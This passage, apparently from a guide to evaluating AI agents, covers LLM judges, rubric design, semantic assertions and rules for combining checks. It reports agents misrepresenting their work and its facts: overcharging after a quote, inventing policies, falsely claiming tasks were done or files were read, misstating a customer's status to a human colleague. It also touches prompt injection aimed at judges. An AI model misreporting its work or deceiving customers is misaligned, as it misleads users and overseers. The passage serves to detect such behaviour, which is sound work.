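A judge that can run code could also alter the evidence, so Gandalf starts only after the agent's run ends. It works on a temporary copy of the files under a separate user account, and its tools can't change the original work or the environment's data. It also doesn't see the criteria's weights.

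The researchers tested the four designs on BankerVerifierBench, a dataset of 24 tasks from a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, such as building a valuation model in Excel and presenting it in PowerPoint. A typical task would take a banker about five hours. Each task has one agent run and a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria, for a total of 2,464 criteria. To get trustworthy answers, the researchers had two practicing investment bankers open the files and judge every criterion independently. A senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected errors.

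The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because the agents met most of the criteria and both bankers would therefore often have said "met" even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each banker marked about two thirds of the criteria as met, $p_e$ is about 0.55, which gives the reported kappa of 0.82. The criteria are evidently clear enough for experts to apply consistently, though the bankers still disagreed on about one in thirteen.

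### Why accuracy is misleading

According to the final labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria. A judge that answered "met" every time, without opening a file, would therefore be 66.3% accurate, even though it would never find a mistake.

Dücker and colleagues instead report the F1 score for unmet criteria:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unmet criteria the judge marked unmet, $FP$ the number of met criteria it marked unmet, and $FN$ the number of unmet criteria it marked met. The judge that marks every criterion met has an F1 of 0. Marking every criterion unmet gives an F1 of 0.504, so 0.504 is a more sensible floor for this dataset.

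The two measures differ clearly for Agent-as-a-Judge. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, it was right about 81.5% of the criteria, but it accepted 296 of the 831 criteria that the agents had failed, more than a third, and its F1 was only 0.702. Gandalf with the same model wrongly accepted about 115 criteria and wrongly rejected about 111, for an F1 of 0.864.

### How the four designs compared

The researchers also tested the designs on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model. Costs are for one pass over all 24 tasks in each dataset.

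| System | What the judge uses | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks | Cost, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Trace only | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | Extracted text | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, by a fixed workflow | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |
| Gandalf | Files and tools, as needed | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |

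Gandalf made the fewest errors on both datasets, though its lead over Archipelago on the banking files (an F1 of 0.864 against 0.852) could be due to chance. Archipelago did much worse on the assistant tasks, where it rejected about half of the criteria the agents had met. The contents of changed files often don't show whether the agent sent a message or created an appointment.

The trace-only design did better than one might expect from a judge that never sees the finished file. Agents usually write numbers into a spreadsheet through tool calls, which the trace records. AutoRubric was wrong on only 5.9% of banking criteria about whether a figure was correct. Its error rate rose to 17.0% on visual presentation and 16.2% on accounting conventions, which depend on the finished file. For a one-page return summary that the agent writes in a single call, reading the trace might be enough if a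 program has confirmed that the file exists and matches what the call wrote.

Gandalf was also weak on some kinds of criteria, with error rates of 16.1% on those about appearance and 15.4% on those that required tracing a value from one sheet or file to another. All four systems did poorly on the tracing criteria, with error rates from 14.1% to 28.8%. If a rubric depends heavily on such criteria, it may be better to write a program that follows the formulas, or to have a person check them.

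Most of the difference in cost on the banking files probably comes from batching rather than from how the judge reads the files. AutoRubric and Archipelago send their evidence to the model again for every criterion, and a banking task has about a hundred criteria. With the more expensive GPT-5.4 as the judge, AutoRubric cost $189 for one task, and the researchers stopped the test. Gandalf grades half of a task's rubric in one session, so it can reuse what it has already read. When the researchers allowed only four criteria per session, Gandalf's cost rose to $71.85. Its F1 was highest, at 0.880, with 16 criteria per session, which cost $25.72.

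The experiments give less evidence about why Gandalf is accurate. Dücker and colleagues removed the written guidance on banking conventions and the connections to market-data tools, and neither change measurably affected F1. They suggest this is because the agents had often already saved the relevant data in their files, and because many criteria state the expected value. RewardKit, a similar judge from another team, had nearly the same F1 as Gandalf with each of four models and cost 24% to 44% less. This suggests that the shared approach, an agent that inspects the original files, matters more than the details of either system.

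The advantage will probably be somewhat smaller elsewhere, because the researchers derived Gandalf's design from an earlier version of the same banking rubrics, and each dataset has only 24 tasks, each run once. The assistant tasks are a useful check because they are so different, but that dataset isn't public.

### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. When Dücker and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol inside Gandalf, F1 fell only from 0.864 to 0.849, but the new judge wrongly accepted 92 fewer criteria per pass and wrongly rejected 155 more. An evaluator who made this switch would see every agent's score fall for the same work.

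Which error is worse depends on how the scores are used. If they are used to decide whether an agent may issue refunds unsupervised, accepting a false summary is worse. Rejecting good files mainly inconveniences the developers, who have to search those files for faults. An evaluator should therefore report counts of both errors, which can also be used to correct a pass rate for the judge's mistakes.

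### How judges misread criteria

Peng and colleagues examined judges' mistakes more closely, using 2,458 criteria for long research reports and traces of coding agents. The traces averaged about 49,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Each judge read the whole report or trace and decided whether it met one criterion. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

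Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of the reports, scoring 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of the coding traces, scoring 89.4%. Human annotators, compared with the final agreed labels, averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding traces. By early 2026, the best models were about as reliable as an individual annotator on this kind of criterion. Weaker models were much less reliable, especially on the coding traces.

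The first of two typical mistakes was partial satisfaction, where the judge accepts something close to what the criterion requires. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its use of an F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. The judge accepted a row that instead gave the study's market, period and main conclusion. In the lamp example, the judge would make the same mistake if it accepted "We refunded the customer for the lamp" as a statement of the amount.

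The second mistake, requirement expansion, is to add a condition that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a research report that correctly described GitHub's filter for code matching public sources because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. A judge of the return summary might similarly reject a page for omitting the customer's name, though none of the four criteria mentions it.

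Making the judge's prompt stricter or more flexible had inconsistent effects on these mistakes. On a sample of the coding criteria, telling judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that works for one judge model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helps a little, mostly within the first three to five votes. If a judge is right about a criterion with probability $p$ on each attempt, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability

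$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If a judge scores a criterion correctly with probability $p = 0.7$, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.78. For $p = 0.3$ that probability is 0.22, so voting makes a judge that usually misreads a criterion wrong more often. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the coding traces rose by 0.6 points with three votes but fell by 3.6 with nine. Votes from different models may be more useful, because GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding traces.

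Batching did much more harm here than in Gandalf. When a single call contained four or five coding criteria, every judge lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. Gandalf can go back to a file for each criterion, whereas these judges had to answer everything from one reading of a very long text, which may explain the difference.

### When the rubric is at fault

A score can be wrong because the judge gave a wrong verdict, a criterion demanded too much, or nobody wrote down a requirement. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) give examples of all three in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. Their method scores patches (code changes) without running them. An agent explores the code as it was before the change and writes a rubric, typically of about ten criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A judge then reads the problem description, the patch and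 the criteria, again without the weights.

The criteria fall into four groups: which files the patch edits, whether it does what the description asks, whether it damages anything else, and how the resulting code would behave. The researchers scored 7,291 patches for 500 public programming tasks and compared the scores with the tasks' test results. Between a patch that passed its tests and one that failed for the same task, the passing patch had the higher rubric score about 83% of the time. The criteria about damage hardly contributed to this (58% on their own, where chance is 50%), because a patch can easily avoid damaging anything without fixing the problem.

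**Judging errors.** One task asked for a change to the default permissions of uploaded files in Django, a web framework. Four systems submitted patches with the same effective change and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. The judge used the same rubric for all four, so the difference came from its inconsistent verdicts on equivalent code. Such large gaps seem unusual, since repeated judgments of the same patch typically differed by only a few hundredths.

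**Over-specific criteria.** The agent that writes the rubric is supposed to include only requirements that any correct patch would satisfy, but it sometimes includes others. In another Django task, a patch passed all the tests while breaking a feature they didn't cover. The rubric caught this, but the patch's score of 0.083 was far too low, partly because other criteria required the particular mechanism that the official solution used.

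Scoring a solution known to be correct can help find such criteria. The official solutions averaged only 0.81 on their own rubrics, and 9% of them scored below 0.5. A criterion that a known good solution fails is worth checking, although the solution may be imperfect or the judge may be wrong. Scoring good solutions that differ from each other is also useful, because a rubric modeled on the official solution may reject other good ones.

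**Missing criteria** are the hardest rubric flaws to find, because every criterion in the rubric can be reasonable and every verdict correct. Gerek and colleagues didn't measure how often their rubrics left something out. They point out that reviewing the existing criteria can't reveal an omission, so somebody would have to list the requirements without seeing the rubric. A patch for the astronomy package Astropy scored 0.943 even though a malformed line prevented the code from loading. The defect was visible in the patch, so a better criterion or a more careful judge might have caught it. A syntax checker could have too, which is another reason to run programs first.

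Each fault has its own remedy:

| Fault | Example in the return summary | How to find it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | The page says "$40.00 refunded" and the judge marks the amount as missing | Compare the verdict with a person's | Change the judge, its instructions or what it can see |
| Over-specific criterion | The rubric requires a heading "Return authorization", which the task never mentions | Score several good summaries written in different ways | Loosen or delete the criterion |
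| Missing criterion | Nothing requires the page to name the item, so one about the kettle passes | Have someone list the requirements without seeing the rubric | Add the criterion |

The choice of criteria can affect a score more than the judge's inconsistency does. When Gerek and colleagues had the agent write new rubrics for the same 100 tasks, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. The variation between rubrics was about four times the variation between repeated judgments with one rubric. Scores from different versions of a rubric therefore aren't directly comparable, and a designer who adds a criterion should rescore the earlier files.

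### Taking criteria from written procedures

Many organizations already have documents that explain how to do a job. In agent software, these are often "skills", files of instructions that the agent can read before starting. Two benchmarks take criteria from them to score both the steps the agent takes and the files it produces.

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had experienced front-end engineers write a skill for turning a visual design into a working web page, along with rubrics based on the skill's steps. The engineers tied the criteria to events that a judge can observe. For example, a judge might check whether the agent created a file of the design's colors and spacing before building the page's components, rather than whether it planned well.

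Three judge models then scored 92 runs for how well the agent had followed the procedure. Agreement between the judges had a kappa of 0.60 with four rubrics written by the engineers and 0.46 with eight written by a language model. Gupta and Chandwani conclude that expert-written skills make judges more reliable. That is plausible, but the two sets also differed in number and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. Agreement also varied within the engineers' set. Kappa was 0.34 on how well the agent had structured the components and 0.67 on whether it had verified its build, which leaves clearer evidence in the trace.

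Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. On individual runs, the judges' scores had almost no agreement with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the process). The expert and the judges both ranked the same agent last of three, so the scores may be good enough for a rough ranking, but they aren't good enough for deciding whether a particular page is acceptable. Only one expert took part in this comparison, and that person's standards may have been unusual.

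In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent does each of 842 tasks twice from the same starting point, once with the relevant skill and once without it. A second agent compares the traces and files from both runs and turns the differences into draft criteria. Two human experts then split compound criteria, remove superficial ones about formatting, and give vague ones explicit conditions for passing.

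If the shop had a written returns procedure, this method might show that the agent recorded the card in the summary only when it had read the procedure. The designer could then consider making that a criterion. But the method could miss the most basic criteria, because the agent may meet a requirement such as naming the lamp both with and without the procedure. It could also produce criteria that are too specific. The benchmark also scores agents without the skill, and some of their failures may come from not knowing conventions that only the skill mentions.

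Two experts audited a sample of the finished criteria and rated them about 4.5 out of 5 on average. Their ratings were within one point of each other 96% of the time, but agreeing within one point is fairly easy when most ratings are 4 or 5. For criteria about the finished files, the experts judged whether each one was relevant, observable and not redundant, but did not check whether any were missing.

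In the same results, Claude Opus 4.8, the best of eight models, met 85.7% of the criteria for its finished files on average across tasks when it had the skill, but it met all of them in only 40.9% of tasks. The first figure is a useful sign of progress for a developer, but the second matters more to someone who has to send the file to a customer, provided that the criteria are all things the customer needs.

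## Checking what the agent says

An agent can leave the right records and a good summary but still have misled the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer who wanted to upgrade a ticket. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, quoted $69 for the upgrade and the customer agreed, but the agent charged the customer's gift card $209. The final reservation matched the expected one, so the run received full reward.

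Other errors in what an agent says are just as hard to detect from the records. It can omit a required disclosure, such as the Regulation E notice that Yu and colleagues check for. It can invent a policy, as Kimi-K2-Thinking did when it told an airline customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that didn't exist. It can make a promise that the company won't keep, as Mistral-Large-3 did when it offered a $100 certificate to a customer whose membership level didn't qualify. It can also claim to have done work it hasn't. In the lamp return, an agent might say "I've checked that the lamp is eligible" without having called the eligibility tool.

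The agent may also mislead a human colleague. In another airline run, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and saw that her membership was "regular". It then transferred her to a human agent with a note describing her as a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, but the human agent might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

### Writing a semantic assertion

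For a semantic assertion about the agent's words, the designer has to specify the sentence to be judged, when the assertion applies, which part of the trace counts as evidence, and what the verdict should be if the evidence is missing. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule format that helps specify when an assertion applies. "Given" states the conditions, "When" states the request or event that triggers the rule, and "Then" states what the agent must do, must not do or may do. A rule that only says what the agent may do creates no obligation, so the agent can't fail it.

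The return example needs two assertions:

| | Time frame | No promised date |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The agent has refunded the lamp | The agent has offered or made a refund |
| Evidence | The agent's messages to the customer, with the customer's messages as context | The same |
| What must be true | The agent said that the refund takes 5 to 7 business days | The agent did not promise that the money would arrive on or by a particular day |
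| If no message mentions the subject | Not met | Met |
| If part of the conversation is missing | Undecided, unless the rest contains the statement | Undecided, unless the rest contains a promise |

The evidence covers the whole conversation because an agent may reasonably give the time frame when it asks for confirmation and not repeat it after the refund. It includes the customer's messages because the meaning of the agent's words can depend on them. For example, if the customer asks "So I'll have it by Friday?" and the agent answers "Yes", the agent has promised a date without naming one. The return summary doesn't count as evidence because the customer never sees it.

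It is worth trying the assertions on a few invented replies before using them:

| The agent's reply | Time frame | No promised date |
|---|---|---|
| "Your $40 is on its way. Refunds take five to seven working days." | Met | Met |
| "You'll have your $40 back by Friday." | Not met | Not met |
| "Refunds take 5 to 7 business days, so I'd expect it around Friday." | Met | Unclear |

The third reply gives an estimate, and two careful readers could disagree about whether it is a promise. A judge might therefore score it differently from run to run. The designer can settle this by considering the rule's purpose, which is to keep customers from counting on a date. A customer told "around Friday" will probably count on Friday, so the assertion could say "The agent did not name a day on which the money would arrive, even as an estimate", and the third reply would fail. The shop would then have to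 put the same rule in the agent's instructions, because an agent told only not to promise a date could reasonably give an estimate.

The simulated customer also has to give the agent a reason to make a mistake. The agent is unlikely to mention Friday if the customer never asks about it. Quan and colleagues therefore vary the customer's behavior, for example by having the customer say something false or never ask about a required disclosure. They derived 551 rules, most of them from the instructions and tools in τ²-Bench and the rest from a language model's general knowledge of the business. They could turn 504 of them into tests. The agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke six of the rules in 504 runs with a cooperative customer. Another 1,008 runs with more difficult customers raised the total number of broken rules to 89.

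### What to give the judge

*Sapien* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against a policy while they work, asks its judge one narrow yes-or-no question at a time. To check whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, it gives the judge the email and the document but not the rest of the trace. This reduces the judge's exposure to prompt injection, where text in the data is written to act as an instruction. For example, a customer could write "the agent has told me everything it was supposed to". The judge may still be misled by such text in the material it sees, but it can only forbid actions that the programmed rules would have allowed. An evaluator can get similar protection by requiring a run to pass the programmed checks whatever the judge decides.

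The judge can also be given too little context. If it saw only the agent's last message, it couldn't tell that "Yes" was an answer about Friday. The dialogue is enough to check both lamp assertions, but checking a claim such as "I've refunded your card" also requires the tool calls.

Quan and colleagues guard against judge errors about what was said in the conversation by requiring quotations to support each verdict. A program searches the trace for those quotations, and if it can't find them, the assertion stays undecided. The assertions are also fixed before the run, so nobody can adjust them to fit what the agent did.

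An accurate quotation doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since the judge could quote "around Friday" and still be wrong about whether it was a promise. An omission is harder to verify because there is nothing to quote. For the time-frame assertion, the judge could quote the statement if it finds one and otherwise list the messages it searched, which a person could check quickly.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 1,512 DeepSeek runs and confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the full grader had reported (82.6%). This doesn't show how reliable the judge was, because programs made most of the decisions. In the runs with the plain customer, programs carried out 492 of the 579 checks. Only six of the 89 broken rules concerned wrong statements or missing disclosures, but about 60% of the runs with a violation couldn't be identified from the final state alone.

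### Four comparisons to make

A designer who writes assertions one at a time may overlook whole kinds of false statement. Cao and colleagues' framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, provides a checklist of four comparisons:

| Comparison | Question | A failure in the lamp return |
|---|---|---|
| Data reported against data read | Do the facts the agent stated match what its tools returned? | The order shows $40 and the agent says the lamp cost $45 |
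| Policy stated against policy given | Does the agent describe the rules correctly? | The agent says lamps can't be returned once opened, but there is no such rule |
| Action taken against policy | Did the agent do only what the rules allow? | The agent refunds the lamp without confirmation |
| Action claimed against action done | Did the agent do what it said it did? | The agent says it has refunded $40 but never called the refund tool |

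The third comparison belongs with the process constraints. The other three concern the agent's words. Cao and colleagues write the first as

$$I_{df} = \mathbb{1}\big[\forall t:\ \text{data in } A^C_t \subseteq O^{sys}_{\le t}\big]$$

where $A^C_t$ is what the agent communicated at step $t$ and $O^{sys}_{\le t}$ is everything its tools had returned by then. The value is 1 if every piece of data the agent stated had already appeared in a tool result, and 0 otherwise. An agent that guesses the lamp's price before opening the order therefore fails, even if the guess is right.

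Read literally, the formula would accept the kettle's $25 as the price of the lamp, a weakness it shares with AgentLTL's grounding rule. Elkoussy and Perez found that agreement between their rule and a judge that read the trace was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.09). Cao and colleagues compare the figures using a judge that can consider what each one refers to.

An agent also fails the fourth comparison if it does something without telling the customer, such as refunding both the lamp and the kettle but mentioning only the lamp.

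None of the comparisons reliably catches a missing disclosure, because the ones that check the agent's words start from something it said. The designer therefore also needs a separate list of statements the agent must make. The shop's list has only one entry, the 5 to 7 business days, but a bank's could be long.

### How often successes fail the comparisons

Cao and colleagues applied the framework to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark that scores the final database and required pieces of text. Three models from 2025 attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then judged the runs, using the policy, the expected result and the full transcript. A run that τ-bench had passed counted as a clean success only if it also passed six judged checks:

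$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

$U$ is τ-bench's own score. The next four factors are the comparisons in the table, and the last two measure whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain. In the table below, the first number in each cell comes from τ-bench alone and the second from the stricter rule. The chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all four attempts is called pass^4.

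| Model | Success, retail | pass^4, retail | Success, airline | pass^4, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 58% → 24% | 60% → 44% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 31% → 4% | 48% → 30% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 46% → 3% | 40% → 9% | 18% → 2% |

Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks under τ-bench's rule but lower under the stricter one. Pass^4 falls especially steeply because one flagged run out of four fails the task. This also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of clean runs, independently, only 81% of the tasks with four clean runs would still pass ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$).

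The researchers read all 131 airline runs that passed τ-bench but failed the judge's checks, and confirmed the failure in 124 (95%). Policy problems, in words or actions, made up 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations. Mistral-Large-3 most often got data wrong. In one run, it quoted the price for one passenger as the total for three. GPT-5 most often broke the policy in its actions, but it also repeatedly agreed to do something and then didn't make the tool call.

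The results still depend on a judge. The review of the 131 runs shows that most of the judge's accusations were justified, but not how many violations it missed in the runs it cleared. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so its lead is too large if it was lenient toward its own way of talking. The six checks also give every violation the same weight. Charging $209 after quoting $69 is serious, while one of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations was stating who could cancel without referring to the policy. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

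### When the benchmark is at fault

The benchmark partly caused some of the violations. In one airline task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, to change the flight or to add insurance afterwards. It then offered her a new flight for $186, which the policy allows. She accepted, but her message contained the marker that ends a conversation, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The judge recorded that the agent had agreed to an action and not carried it out.

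Cao and colleagues identify three flaws in this case. First, the task's authors hadn't considered that an agent might offer a new booking. Second, the task's written assertions only forbid changing the old reservation, so they would have accepted the booking, but the comparison of the whole database would have failed it. Third, the simulated customer ended the conversation too soon. If the agent had been able to keep its promise, its reward would have dropped from 1 to 0.

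An evaluator can avoid blaming the agent for this by applying the "action claimed against action done" check only if the agent had a turn to act. The agent did make one real mistake in this run, when it transferred the customer to a person after she had firmly asked it not to.

### Separating what happened from what the agent said

Security tests need both kinds of check for the added reason that an agent can refuse a harmful action and still leak information in the refusal. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) has 35 tasks in which agents face threats such as poisoned documents, false identities and misleading tools. The tasks contain 65 state assertions and 37 communication assertions.

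One state assertion checks the refund log and fails the run if any refund went to a customer whose identity the agent hadn't verified, regardless of what the agent told the customer. One communication assertion fails the run if the agent's replies disclose anything from a protected document, such as a guarantor's passport number or address. The agent can fail this assertion without making an unauthorized tool call. As in τ-bench, failing either kind of assertion reduces the score to zero, so one leak fails a run even if its records are perfect.

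Aleksandrov and colleagues ran 14 models with and without a simulated user. The share of runs that broke an assertion rose from 26.9% without a user to 41.1% with one, though the runs with a user also had longer conversations and more opportunities for the environment to change. Communication assertions accounted for 18.1% of the failures with a user, a sizable share given that they affect the score in only nine of the 35 tasks.

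GPT-4o judged the communication assertions and received the whole trace and all of a task's assertions at once. The researchers checked 60 of its decisions and agreed with 56. Most of the four disagreements came from assertions that depended too much on particular wording. In one case, the agent had refused to pass on dangerous code and given a safe summary instead, but the judge failed it for not mentioning "raw SQL". The shop would make the same mistake if it required the agent to say "I can't promise a date", when it only wants the agent not to promise one.

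### Can judges spot false claims of success?

An agent's most damaging false statement is often that the task is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether judges notice this claim, using 9,876 published runs from τ²-Bench. In 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and did not admit failure. Advani labeled these runs false successes.

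Five judge models read a sample of runs, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and gave a confidence score. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Human review of the 10% of runs this judge rated most suspicious would cover 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% if the runs were chosen at random.

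A small classifier that uses words and pairs of words found 72% at the same review rate, but half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. Advani trained it on labeled runs from the same benchmark. Its AUROC fell from above 0.8 to about 0.7 or slightly less when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a shop would need its own labeled examples.

The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when Advani removed the agent's last message (0.64 against 0.58), and giving it the full task specification didn't improve on that. Current judges may do better than the older ones in this study. The labels are also imperfect. If an agent refunded the kettle and accurately reported a $25 refund, the run would still count as a false success because the task had failed.

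The judges also had a harder job than checking a semantic assertion. They had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded, which often can't be determined from the conversation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) divide the work more sensibly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked coding agents to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. A program determines which files the agent read, counting a file if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. The judge receives this list with the agent's reply and report, and decides only how the agent described its coverage.

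Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, the agent left at least one file unread. Smyth and colleagues sort these incomplete reviews into three groups:

- In 52.8%, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything.
- In 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap.
- In 19.6%, it admitted the gap.

The researchers chose large collections to encourage skipping of files, so these rates won't apply to every task. Agents that made the false claims also did worse work, missing 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

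The lamp return can use the same division. A program lists what the agent did, for instance "identity verified, order opened, $40 refunded, eligibility tool not called". The judge reads this list and the agent's messages and decides whether the agent claimed any action that isn't on the list. The judge no longer has to infer from a confident message whether the refund went through.

### When a program is enough

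Sharma and colleagues recommend separating rules that a program can check exactly from those that need judgment. When checking what the agent says, programs work best on values that can be written in only a few ways. If the shop requires the agent to give the customer a refund reference, a program can take the reference from the payment record and search the agent's messages for it. A program can also search for a protected passport number, but it could miss one that the agent spells out or gives in two parts.

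Amounts and times need more care. In one of Cao and colleagues' runs, a tool returned a departure time of 23:00 and Kimi-K2-Thinking told the customer 5:00 PM. A program that searched for "23:00" would catch this error but would also reject the correct "11 PM". A program that converts between time formats could accept both correct forms, but it would also have to match each time to the right flight.

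A designer can sometimes remove the need for a judge by changing the tools. The shop could provide a `send_refund_notice` tool that sends the customer an approved sentence about the 5 to 7 business days. A program could then check the time-frame assertion by looking for the call. The assertion about dates would still need a judge, because the agent could send the notice and add, in its own words, that the money should arrive by Friday.

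## Combining the checks into a verdict

After a run of the lamp return, the evaluator has four results, each between 0 and 1, for the records, the process, the summary and the agent's messages. To combine them into one verdict, the designer must decide how much a good result in one layer can make up for a bad one in another. Common rules for combining results differ mainly on this point.

| Rule | Formula | What other merits can make up for |
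|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | $\prod_k \mathbb{1}[s_k \ge t_k]$ | Nothing below its pass mark |
| Weighted average | $\sum_k w_k s_k$ | Any failure, at a price set by its weight |
| Gates, then a graded score | $g \times q$ | Nothing a gate covers, but faults within $q$ can offset each other |
| Completion minus penalty | $\max(0,\, C - P)$ | Any violation that costs less than the completed work earns |
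| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_k s_k\right)^{1/n}$ | A low score in part, a zero never |
| Minimum | $\min_k s_k$ | Nothing, because only the lowest score counts |

Here $s_k$ is the score of layer $k$, $t_k$ is its pass mark, $w_k$ is its weight (the weights add up to 1) and $n$ is the number of layers. The gate $g$ is 1 if the run passes every gated check and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a quality score. $C$ is the share of the task completed and $P$ is the total penalty. ThinkingBox's product of checks is the first rule with every pass mark set to 1.

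### Four runs of the lamp return

Four invented runs show how much the choice matters. The rubric gives the amount a weight of 4, the item 3, the card 2 and the remaining work 1.

| Run | What goes wrong | State | Process | Rubric | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refunds before the customer confirms; summary omits the remaining work | 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | Refunds $65 after the customer agrees without reading closely | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
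| C | Summary gives the wrong amount | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | Summary omits the card | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

B passes on process because the rule in this example only requires some confirmation to have come first. The next table applies each combining rule. For the penalty rule, completion is the average of the other three layers, and each broken process rule subtracts 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
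|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Every layer, rubric pass mark 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Equal-weight average | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gates on state and process, then rubric | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Completion minus penalty | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.67 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Scoring only the state is enough for the shop's accountant to check whether the right money reached the right card. Requiring a pass on every layer is better for deciding whether the agent can work unsupervised, and only D would qualify. The gated score suits a shop where staff correct the summaries anyway. It measures the quality of the paperwork once the agent has handled the money and the procedure properly. As written, it ignores the agent's messages, which makes no difference here, but a shop that worries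 about promised dates should make the assertion about them a gate too.

The average is useful for tracking one agent's progress across versions. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the agent, because it gives A, which moved money without permission, almost the same score as C, which made a clerical mistake. If the designer doubled the weight of the rubric, A would stay at 0.89 and C would fall to 0.84.

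The minimum also ranks A above C, but for a different reason. It compares two thirds of the process rules with six tenths of the rubric points as if they were on the same scale, though nobody calibrated the two scores to represent equal harm. The geometric mean has the same weakness, and under it A and C tie because $2/3 \times 0.9 = 0.6$. A gate avoids the comparison because each layer only passes or fails.

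### What strictness costs

Requiring every layer can make a fairly good agent look bad. If an agent passes each of four layers 90% of the time, and the layers are independent, it passes all four in

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

or 66% of runs. But real layers are rarely independent. If the failures always fell on the same runs, the agent would pass 90% of the time, and if they never did, 60%. The four separate pass rates don't show where in this range the agent lies, so an evaluator has to keep the results of each run together and count.

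Failures often coincide because several checks depend on one decision. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 work tasks, using programs to check the files and records that the agents left. In one task, the agent had to collect two documents from each of six people, archive the latest versions, fill in a register and remind only those with something missing. With GPT-5.6 Luna in the Hermes harness, the agent overlooked one participant's valid declaration, so it recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. The archive, register and reminder were consistent with each other but all wrong, and the run scored 0. The same model in the Goose harness kept the declaration and scored 1.

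Averaging the checks doesn't avoid this problem. It counts one mistake several times, so how much the score drops depends on how many later checks the designer happened to write.

Layers can also fail on different runs. An agent that verifies the customer and then gives up fails the state check, but it breaks no ordering rule and promises no date. If its only other failures are refunds that break the ordering rule by coming too early but leave correct records, its state and process failures never happen on the same run, and its overall pass rate is lower than it would be if those failures were independent.

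### Checks that never ran

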